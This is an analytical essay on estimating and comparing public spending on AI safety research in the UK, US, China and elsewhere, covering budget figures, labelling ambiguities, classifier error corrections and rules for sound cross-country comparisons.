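The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Most budget documents use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

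Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

NIST could spend less than $10 million through CAISI and still comply, but some accounts don't make this clear. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) keeps the words "up to". A letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), instead refers to "$10 million allocated", and the Associated Press uses similar wording.

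Three larger figures have circulated for later years:

- The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) provides up to $15 million for fiscal 2027. Part of this would go to grants for securing AI chips and verifying where they are.
- A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.
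- Obernolte also proposed raising the authorisation to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient but admitted that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed.

Michael Kratsios, now the White House science and technology director, told Congress in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). But on 12 November, six weeks into fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its own bill, so the $10 million for 2026 is the latest enacted figure.

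The House report would also cut NIST's total budget by 30%, to $1.3 billion. Even if CAISI's funding ceiling rises, related work elsewhere in NIST, such as the Information Technology Laboratory's AI programme, could easily get less money.

NSF also funds safety research, though the official AI table has no line for it. NSF's clearest safety programme dates from 2023, when NSF and Open Philanthropy, a large private funder, offered $20 million for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. As in the Alignment Project, the $20 million included private money. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards that year. An up-to-date figure for NSF would require going through its awards.

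### Other institutes and the European Union

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, but the government may not spend it evenly.

Singapore's government chose an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre started in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trust technologies, which include ways of analysing data without exposing private information. That funding predates the institute and covers a different, wider subject.

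Japan and South Korea also placed their institutes inside larger organisations. Japan's is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea's is in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Counting either organisation's whole budget would greatly overstate safety spending, because both do a lot of unrelated work.

The European Commission's AI Office is harder to classify because it both enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and promotes AI in Europe. The Commission set aside about €46.5 million to establish it, most of which should count as administration rather than research. A 2025 tender for technical help with AI safety, including the assessment of risks from advanced models, is more relevant. It is worth about €9 million, though some of the work may be routine testing rather than research.

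The EU's research grants come from Horizon Europe. Its calls often combine safety with other aims, as in a 2021 call titled "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI". Robustness, meaning that a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions, is a common topic in safety research, but energy efficiency is not. The budget for such a call is an upper limit on its safety funding, and finding the actual amount would require examining the winning projects.

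The table gives the latest amounts for 2025 and 2026, including older commitments that cover those years.

| Body or programme | Amount | Period | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025–26 | Allocation | Whole institute |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Plan | Whole institute |
| UK AI Security Institute, addition | £120 million | Not stated | Announced October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
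| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Not stated | Size of fund in February 2026 | Grants, partly with company money |
| UKRI, "responsible and trustworthy AI" | None given in its strategy | – | – | One of six AI priorities |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted ceiling | Whole centre |
| US CAISI | Up to $15 million | Fiscal 2027 | House committee proposal | Whole centre, including chip-security grants |
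| NIST's AI research and measurement | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted minimum | Includes CAISI |
| US agencies together, AI safety | None given in the AI budget table | Fiscal 2026 | – | – |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Announcement | Whole institute |
| EU AI Office, safety tender | About €9 million | Tender of 2025 | Planned contract value | Outside technical help |

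Adding up the column would be a mistake, because some rows contain others and most of the periods differ.

### Why an institute's budget is not a country's total

DSIT's research plans include the AI Security Institute's entire budget, though the institute does more than research. It describes its work as research, building infrastructure, and working with other governments and companies to shape policy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its operating model depends on access to the most advanced AI models before their release. Routine testing of those models may not count as research.

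The gap is probably wider at CAISI. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave it five areas of focus:

- the spread of AI through the American economy
- international conditions that favour the adoption of American AI
- competition between the United States and China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

The last two overlap with safety research, while the first three are mostly economic and foreign policy. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of the $10 million goes to each.

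Budgets also leave out resources that an institute gets from elsewhere. The UK institute can use the national AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, but Civil Service World lists the expansion of that resource as a separate item in the action plan. An institute that had to rent its computers would report higher spending for the same research. Companies also give the UK institute early access to their models, which is valuable but has no price in its accounts.

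The largest omission is probably spending by other public bodies. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency for high-risk research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to find ways of giving mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. That is nearly as much as the AI Security Institute receives in a year, though ARIA planned to spend it over several years. DSIT's plans give ARIA £220 million for 2026–27 but don't separate out AI, so they don't show the programme's funding.

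Reported American spending has similar gaps. IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect hidden behaviours that attackers have planted in AI models. This is safety research by most definitions, but it appears in neither CAISI's budget nor the official table of US AI research.

An institute's budget can overstate a country's spending on safety research because it includes other costs, and understate it because it leaves out grants from other public bodies. Suppose that half of a £60 million annual institute budget pays for research and that other public bodies spend £45 million a year on safety grants. The country then spends £75 million a year on safety research, 40% of it through the institute. A country with the same institute and no other grants would spend £30 million, but comparing the institutes' budgets would suggest that the two countries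 spend the same.

### How labels change the total

Funders describe related work as "safe", "secure", "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI. These labels overlap, but each covers some projects that the others don't. The table below is a rough guide to how funders tend to use them.

| Hypothetical project | Safety | Security | Responsible or trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model from deceiving its operators | Yes | Often | Often |
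| Keep thieves from copying a model | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| Reduce racial bias in a hiring tool | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Use AI to find flaws in a power grid's software | Rarely | Yes | No |

The British announcement of October 2026 shows how much a spending figure can depend on what counts as AI safety research. HM Treasury lists £415 million under the heading "AI Security", of which £120 million goes to the AI Security Institute. The rest is £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds cyber vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defence. Most of these projects use AI to protect people or computers. They may well reduce harm from AI, for example by detecting an outbreak that someone caused with a chatbot's help, but few of them study how to make AI systems themselves safer.

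Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) applies the label to an even larger total of about £600 million, five times the amount for the institute. The additional £185 million or so presumably comes from other parts of the package, such as £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. Reuters explains in the article, but not in the headline, that the money is "largely geared" towards health and security threats.

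"Responsible AI" can be read more broadly. UKRI wants to make AI "safe, secure, responsible and trustworthy", and its strategy treats these as one aim. To pursue it, UKRI plans to support research on safety, assurance, explainability and bias, along with social measures for deploying AI well. It also wants the projects it funds to develop AI responsibly, and will make the tools and training for this compulsory where appropriate. On the broadest reading, UKRI's whole AI budget of £244 million for 2026–27 counts as spending on responsible AI. Adding the AI Security Institute's £60 million would give £304 million, but it is unknown how much of UKRI's budget goes to safety research.

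Labels can also make a government's total spending look smaller. When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though work on bias would still count as trustworthy AI at UKRI. A search for "AI safety institute" in British budgets would also show the spending disappearing in 2025, although the institute still received £66 million that year.

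Some American agencies now use the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence". A NIST topic page that dates from 2017 is now titled *Super intelligence*, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". If the term spreads to grant descriptions, a search for "AI" will find fewer American awards even if the research doesn't change. Analysts can add the new term to their searches, but they would also have to check for grants that use "superintelligence" in its older sense, an AI system far more capable than people.

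A single passage sometimes mixes the labels "safety" and "security". The House Appropriations Committee's report has a paragraph headed "Open Source AI Safety" that directs NIST to study the security risks of AI models that anyone can download. A word search could classify the paragraph under either label, but the paragraph gives no amount for the work.

### China and the meaning of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Shipin anquan* is food safety, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity and *guojia anquan* is national security. *Rengong zhineng anquan* can therefore mean either AI safety or AI security, and only the context can show which, if the writer meant to distinguish them at all.

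Official English translations render the Chinese word *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a document with the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but the committee's own name, which also contains *anquan*, is usually translated as the National Technical Committee on Cybersecurity. The results of searching English translations for "safety" therefore depend partly on translators' word choices.

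Four invented grant titles show what happens in a keyword count. Suppose an analyst searches AI grants for *anquan*:

| Project | Does the search find it? | Is it AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| *Anquan* of large language models under hostile prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Image recognition for *anquan* in coal mines | Yes | No |
| Machine learning for food *anquan* inspections | Yes | No |
| Interpretable reasoning in neural networks | No | Yes, on many definitions |

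The search counts three safety projects, but there are only two, and it finds just one of them. Requiring the full phrase *rengong zhineng anquan* would remove the mine and food inspection projects, but it would still include ordinary cybersecurity and could drop the language model project. Adding *duiqi*, the word for alignment, would find some of the missed work but also bring in projects on aligning medical images.

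The only reliable way to tell whether an award belongs in the total is to read the project description, but the NSFC, China's main funder of basic research, does not publish its abstracts. An analyst therefore often has to decide from the title alone.

The NSFC's major research plan on explainable and generalisable methods for next-generation AI is one of the more promising places to look for Chinese safety funding, because explainability helps people check what an AI system is doing and why. But the plan also covers the basic principles of deep learning and the use of AI in other sciences, so counting all of it would overstate safety funding. A count limited to programmes with *anquan* in their names would miss the plan's explainability research and understate the total.

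The AI megaproject that Colvin and colleagues examined continues as a national major project on next-generation AI. If the 2026 round again gives no amount for each task, analysts will be able to list its safety topics but not their funding. Dividing the total budget equally among tasks, as Colvin and colleagues did, would be less reliable for safety research than for AI as a whole, because the safety estimate might depend on one or two tasks.

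China also has no obvious figure comparable to the £60 million for the UK institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in talks with foreign institutes, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its members' budgets cover far more than safety, and a budget for the network itself would leave out most of their research.

### Published comparisons of safety funding

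Published comparisons of safety funding are usually between individual institutions. In November 2026 the Associated Press wrote that CAISI's $10 million a year was about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the exchange rate in Reuters' story, £600 million to $800 million, the British institute's £60 million is worth $80 million, or eight times CAISI's budget.

The ratio fairly summarizes the two institutions' budgets before the British increase, though the American amount is an upper limit. It is less useful for comparing countries, and it varies a good deal with the choice of figures.

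| American figure | British figure | American amount as a share of the British |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, $10 million | Plan for 2026–27, £60 million | 13% |
| CAISI, $10 million | Plan plus a quarter of the £120 million addition, £90 million | 8% |
| CAISI in the House proposal, $15 million | Plan plus a quarter of the addition, £90 million | 13% |
| All of NIST's AI research and measurement, $55 million | Plan for 2026–27, £60 million | 69% |

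The last row overstates US spending on safety research, because NIST's AI work includes measurement research that has little to do with safety. But the British institute also spends some of its money on other things. The true ratio for the research that both organisations do could lie well inside this range. None of the rows includes spending by ARIA, UKRI, NSF or the defence agencies.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares the British fund's original size with about $12 million from Open Philanthropy, which it calls the largest philanthropic funder in the field. The comparison suggests how much a few million pounds can matter to a small research community. However, it does not isolate public money, because the British fund had private partners from the beginning. It also compares two different kinds of figures, one fund's total and a funder's grants over a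 given period.

### Counting papers instead

Because spending data are poor, some analysts count publications instead. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, used a trained classifier to find AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. It found that these articles made up about 2% of all AI research. About 40% of the safety articles had American authors and about 12% had Chinese authors.

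Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models. It reported in 2025 that the number had more than doubled in a year. Its count covers a narrower subject than the Observatory's, so the two cannot be combined.

Publication counts cover many countries with one method, don't depend on what a government calls its institute, and use papers that other researchers can inspect. They also include work that a university paid for out of block funding. But a classifier that uses English abstracts will miss work published only in Chinese, and a paper with authors in two countries may be counted for both.

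The more serious problem is that a paper does not reveal who paid for it. AI companies and philanthropists fund much of the field. To get from papers to public spending, an analyst would need two more numbers. If a country produces *n* papers, governments pay for a share *g* of them and each of those costs *c* on average, then:

Public spending = *n* × *g* × *c*

A government can spend more on AI safety research than another even if its country publishes fewer papers. Suppose one country publishes 400 safety papers and another publishes 120, roughly the ratio of American to Chinese articles in the Observatory's data. If each paper costs $100,000, and the government pays for 20% of the papers in the first country and 80% in the second, the first government spends $8 million and the second spends $9.6 million. These shares and costs are invented, but such a difference is plausible where companies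 do most of the research in one country and universities do most of it in the other.

Analysts can estimate the number of government-funded papers because authors often acknowledge their funders and give a grant number. They could also match the grant numbers to NSF or NSFC records to find each grant's value. One grant can fund many papers, so its value should be counted only once.

Even a complete match would miss work that never becomes a paper. Safety institutes test models under agreements with companies and may keep the results confidential. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by August 2026, according to the Associated Press, while its $10 million ceiling remained in place. A publication count would show its work falling to zero even if its staff were doing as much as before.

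## Which comparisons of safety spending hold up

Without national totals for AI safety research, every comparison has to rely on partial figures. It takes fairly little evidence to show that a government spent at least a certain amount, but showing that one country spends more than another takes far more than governments now publish.

### A minimum amount

To show that a government spent at least a given sum, an analyst needs records of payments, descriptions of the work and the public share of the money. The records can be very incomplete, because anything missing would only raise the true total, but the minimum is unreliable if it includes money that doesn't belong in it.

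The UK AI Security Institute's £5 million Challenge Fund is a simple case. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure among the fund's subjects. The announcement supports the claim that Britain set aside at least £5 million for research on AI safety and security, but not that it spent the money. If accounts later showed that ten safety projects had been paid £1.5 million, it would be correct to say that Britain had spent at least that much, regardless of what else the government funds.

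The £100 million that Britain announced for an AI taskforce in April 2023 is an unreliable lower bound on its spending on safety research. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". (Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT.) The UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given in October, described the same sum as "already invested" and counted it as funding for AI safety. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, so much of the money may well have paid for safety work, but neither text gives the amount that did.

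### Missing figures are not zeros

A minimum leaves open how much else a government spent, so the unknown part can't be treated as zero. Aid statisticians record zeros and unknowns differently. Donor countries label their projects with "Rio markers", which show whether a project aims at goals such as limiting climate change. Under the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a score of 0 means that someone examined the project and found no such aim. If nobody has assessed it, the entry is NULL.

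Development Initiatives, an organisation that analyses aid data, found in *Climate finance* (2024) that donors had not screened $37.4 billion of their 2009 aid for climate aims. That aid included a project for "reforestation for renewable energy in Rwanda".

Most entries for AI safety spending are NULL in this sense. UKRI names responsible and trustworthy AI as a priority but gives no amount, and the US table of AI research has no safety line. A chart that showed these as zeros next to the British institute's £60 million would be wrong, because the amounts are unknown.

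A finding that a funder supports no safety projects is informative only if someone has searched its awards. If analysts read 1,000 randomly chosen awards from one funder and find no safety projects, they can be about 95% confident that safety projects make up less than 0.3% of its awards (by the rule of thumb of three divided by the sample size). This limits the number of safety awards but not the money spent on them, because the analysts could have missed a single very large award. The sample also doesn't cover block funding.

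### Why a small share is hard to measure

Reading every award takes a long time, so analysts usually rely on keywords or a trained classifier. The formula for Fundstat's errors, *m* = *rt* + *f*(1 − *t*), also applies to these methods, where *m* is the measured share, *t* the true share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate.

Suppose a funder has 100,000 awards, of which 200, or 0.2%, are for AI safety. A classifier with a recall of 85% finds 170 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also wrongly labels 998 of the other 99,800 as safety awards. The total is 1,168 awards, or about 1.2%, nearly six times the true share. About one in seven of the awards it labels as safety is correctly labeled.

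This classifier is right about 99% of the awards, but it would report a share of 1% for a funder with no safety research at all. If the true share doubled to 0.4%, the measured share would rise by only 14%. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point for statistical offices that a classifier can be very accurate on individual cases and still produce a badly biased total.

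Analysts can correct for these errors by solving the formula for *t*, which gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. But they need to know the false-positive rate very precisely. In the example, an analyst who put the rate at 0.8% instead of 1% would get a corrected share of 0.44%, more than twice the true share. At 1.2%, the corrected share would be negative.

Estimating the rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 10,000 awards that people had checked and found unrelated to safety. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers rare kinds of rule-breaking online content, reaches the same conclusion about where checking is needed.

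Replacing negative results with zero creates another error, because it removes the estimates that are too low and keeps those that are too high. In the simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the corrected estimates were too high when at most 5% of people had been infected and the test wrongly flagged at least 5% of uninfected people. An analyst who replaced negative results with zero for twenty funders and added up the results could easily find safety spending that doesn't exist.

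A better approach is to narrow the search first. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that correction becomes meaningless when only about one case in a thousand is real. It therefore applies the correction only within the reports that an initial search found, 78% of which were real cases. For AI safety, people could read all 1,168 awards that the classifier picked out. This would take far less work than checking 10,000 negatives and would give a reliable minimum of 170 awards, though it can't recover the 30 that the classifier missed.

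### Whether a funder's safety spending rose

A claim about a trend in safety spending holds up only if the figures use the same definition, cover the same programmes and come from the same budget stage every year, and are adjusted for inflation. If a classifier produced the figures, someone also has to check its errors in more than one year.

The planned fall in the UK institute's budget, from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in 2026–27, meets most of these conditions. Both amounts come from one document and cover the whole institute. They show what DSIT planned before the extra £120 million was announced in October 2026, but not how much the British government as a whole spends on safety research.

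Comparing departments' total safety spending would be misleading, because programmes can move between departments. According to Computer Weekly, the institute is due to move from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and UKRI to a new business and science department. DSIT's safety spending would then appear to collapse even if no project lost money. A change of remit is harder to spot. When the institute changed its name in 2025, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute's budget alone would not show how much work moved from one subject to another.

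Climate finance has had this problem for years, because its measured growth depends on how unscreened aid is counted. Development Initiatives counted all of the aid that donors labelled as mainly about climate and 40% of the aid they labelled as partly about climate, and found a rise from $4.5 billion in 2009 to $22.4 billion in 2022, about fivefold. If unscreened aid contained the same mix of projects as screened aid, the rise was from $8.9 billion to $24.1 billion, less than threefold.

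Development Initiatives also trained a model on the projects that Britain's foreign ministry counted as climate finance in 2022, then applied it to earlier years. By the 2022 standard, the ministry's climate finance had grown by 7% since 2016, compared with the official 34%. Some of the difference could come from changes in how officials write project descriptions, but the gap is large enough to make the official trend doubtful.

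Meertens and colleagues show how a check that worked in one year can fail in the next. Suppose analysts check a random sample of the funder's awards in the first year and find that about 15% of the classifier's hits are real and about 3 in every 10,000 of the awards it rejects are misses. They apply these rates to a later year, in which the true share has doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%. Their estimate for that year is only 0.22%, and a bigger first-year sample wouldn't correct it, because a larger share of the hits is now real.

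Research papers give firmer evidence of growth in AI safety research than spending records do. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post published in 2026, used one language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes one conference that had not yet taken place. The model can't have mislabelled more than about 0.3% of non-safety papers as safety in 2019, so that error rate would have to have risen sharply to explain much of the increase. Governments plausibly paid for some of this growth, but the post does not measure how much.

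### Whether one funder gives safety a larger share

To compare the shares that two funders spend on safety, we need to use the same definition of safety research for both and estimate the classifier's errors separately for each. Without those estimates, two funders with equal shares can look quite different. The table uses invented funders and assumes a recall of 85% throughout.

| Funder | True safety share | False-positive rate | Measured share |
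|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.17% |
| B | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.67% |
| C | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.01% |

A appears to give safety a 75% larger share of its awards than B does, although their true shares are the same. C's true share is three times A's, yet it appears smaller. The false-positive rates could plausibly differ by half a percentage point if, for example, A funds a lot of engineering and its abstracts often mention "robust" controllers or machine safety.

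If error rates are equal for both funders, the funders will be ranked in the right order, as with countries in Fundstat. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the same result for two groups of molecules. But using the same software for both funders doesn't guarantee equal error rates, so this should be tested.

In a sound comparison, the same reviewers might read all the AI awards of two funders without knowing which funder made each one. Suppose they assign 8% of the first funder's AI money to safety and 2% of the second's. If the shares are 5% and 1% under a narrower definition of safety, the first funder still spends the larger share on it.

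Funders' own labels are no substitute for this. *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance* (Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli, 2022) applied one classifier to 2.7 million aid projects. According to Development Initiatives, the classifier agreed with about 90% of the projects that Canada had labelled as mainly about climate, but with only about 19% of Japan's. Poor project descriptions may explain part of the gap, since the classifier used only those descriptions. Even so, the two countries clearly don't use the label in the same way.

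Applying their method to AI safety would take more labelled data. The team trained its model on 1,500 projects that people had classified. If 0.2% of awards were for safety, a random sample of 1,500 would include only about three, so analysts would have to search for more examples.

Shares from different studies are not comparable. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that safety made up about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022, while the count of conference papers gives 4.2% for 2019 to 2026. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes a deliberately broad definition that includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. The conference count puts fairness and much reliability work in other classes, yet its share is higher, probably because it covers later years and only three conferences, where safety may be more common than in AI research as a whole.

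### Whether one country spends more than another

In his June 2023 *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said that with the taskforce's £100 million Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". That may have been true, but it is hard to verify because the April announcement had also given the money other purposes, and other governments published no safety totals to compare it with.

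Two countries can be ranked on safety spending only if the least one could be spending is more than the most the other could be. A small country's total AI budget is sometimes low enough to serve as that maximum. Suppose one government spends $20 million a year on all AI research and testing, and another spends $30 million a year on grants that reviewers have confirmed as safety research. The second spends more on safety even if the first spends its whole AI budget on it.

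The published figures are far too imprecise to show whether Britain or the United States spends more on AI safety. The British institute's £60 million (about $80 million) is not all for research, and the US request of $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026 includes no separate figure for safety. American safety spending could be well below the British figure or several times higher. It is much more certain that the British institute has a larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISI, since even half of the British amount would be four times CAISI's ceiling of $10 million.

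The order of countries can also change with the definition of safety spending, so an analyst estimates a low and a high figure for each country under each reasonable definition. Country A ranks above country B only if A's low figure is above B's high figure under every one of those definitions.

| Definition of safety research | Country A ($ million) | Country B ($ million) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
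| Alignment and oversight only | 30–45 | 12–20 | A is ahead |
| Also robustness and model testing | 60–90 | 35–55 | A is ahead |
| Also fairness, security and trustworthy AI | 110–180 | 150–260 | Unclear |

In this invented case, an analyst can write that A spends more on alignment and oversight, but not that A spends more on AI safety. A "reasonable" definition has to be one that funders or researchers actually use, because otherwise someone could always invent one that reverses the result. The rule will leave many pairs of countries unranked.

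A dispute over climate finance shows why comparisons need to be this strict. Development Initiatives cites an estimate that Japan's fair share of climate finance was about $6.0 billion and Britain's was $2.9 billion. By their own reports, Japan comfortably exceeded its share and Britain provided less than half of its own. But Japan gave mostly loans and counted the full value of projects that were only partly about climate, while Britain gave nearly all grants and had a reputation for counting conservatively, so whether Japan did better depends on whose method is used.

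ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with Chinese authors. These counts are good evidence that American researchers published more in English, but they can't show which government spent more.

### What percentage of AI research money goes to safety

Claims about the percentage of AI research spending that goes to safety are the hardest to support, because they require two reliable totals. The safety spending has to be part of the AI spending, and both totals have to cover the same agencies, years and budget stage. Uncertainty in either total makes the percentage uncertain too.

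Suppose US agencies spend between $40 million and $120 million a year on safety research, a range invented for this example. The official figure for all AI research in fiscal 2025 is $2,357 million for the AI area alone and $4,191 million with AI work in other areas. The lowest possible percentage is the low safety figure divided by the high AI figure, and the highest is the reverse:

- Lowest: 40 / 4,191 = 1.0%
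- Highest: 120 / 2,357 = 5.1%

The safety figure is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the AI figure by a factor of nearly 1.8, so the percentage is uncertain by a factor of more than 5. The range can be narrower if the same choice affects both totals. If the $40 million covers only the AI area and the $120 million covers all areas, dividing each by the matching AI figure gives 1.7% and 2.9%. An analyst may report this narrower range only after showing that the figures match in this way.

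Using British figures carelessly gives much worse results. Dividing the AI Security Institute's £60 million by UKRI's £244 million AI budget puts safety at 25% of British spending on AI research. But the institute's money is not part of UKRI's budget, and adding it to the total lowers the share to 20%. Also adding a tenth of UKRI's budget for researcher-proposed projects lowers it to 16%, and assuming that only half of the institute's budget pays for research lowers it to 8%. None of these is a national percentage, because they all omit safety grants from other bodies.

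A percentage for a single funder is much more realistic. Suppose reviewers read all of a funder's AI awards for one year, worth $1 billion, and find $40 million that is clearly for safety and $20 million that they disagree about. The funder then spent between 4% and 6% of its AI award money on safety.

### Are rough figures worth having?

The strongest argument for rough estimates is that they can rule out bad ones. Acharya and Arnold had only "low to moderate confidence" in their estimate for China. They were more confident in rejecting much higher estimates, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. If they had refused to give an estimate, claims of tens of billions would have gone unanswered.

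Development Initiatives gives other reasons to measure a category with unclear boundaries. Governments need to know how far spending falls short of what is needed, whether it is rising, and which countries are doing less than they promised. A number can also put pressure on governments. The United States told the UN climate convention that the goal of $100 billion a year had probably increased climate funding.

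Colvin and colleagues were more sceptical at the outset, hypothesising in 2019 that Chinese sources were too vague about timing, origin and purpose to support credible comparisons with US spending. The misuse of the Tianjin figure supports their caution. People who cite a figure also don't always repeat the warning attached to it. The Next Web (2019) quoted Acharya and Arnold's warning about their figures, but Beraja and colleagues later cited the upper limit without the warning.

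Better data may not end such disputes. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts climate finance at $136.7 billion in 2024. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* gives $33 billion to $45 billion for the same year. Oxfam counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, and discounts projects whose climate aims it considers overstated. The OECD measures the money that moved and Oxfam measures the effort that donors made, but people use both figures to judge whether rich countries kept their promise. Development Initiatives quotes a group of the poorest countries as saying that the lack of a common definition "undermines the trust between parties".

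A rough figure is useful when the decision would be the same anywhere in its range. If a minister wants to know whether safety gets at least 10% of the AI research budget, an estimate of 1% to 5% is enough to answer no. It would be too rough to show whether safety's share had risen from 2% to 3%, or to rank two countries with overlapping ranges.

Rough figures are riskiest when they are used as targets. The share of aid that donors labelled as climate-related rose from 7% in 2009 to 27%, and most of the increase came from projects with the weaker of the two labels, which is easier to justify. A government that promised to spend 10% of its AI research money on safety could meet much of that target by relabelling existing work on robust or trustworthy AI. If it had to publish its definition and a list of the awards it counted, outsiders could at least check how much of the money was new.
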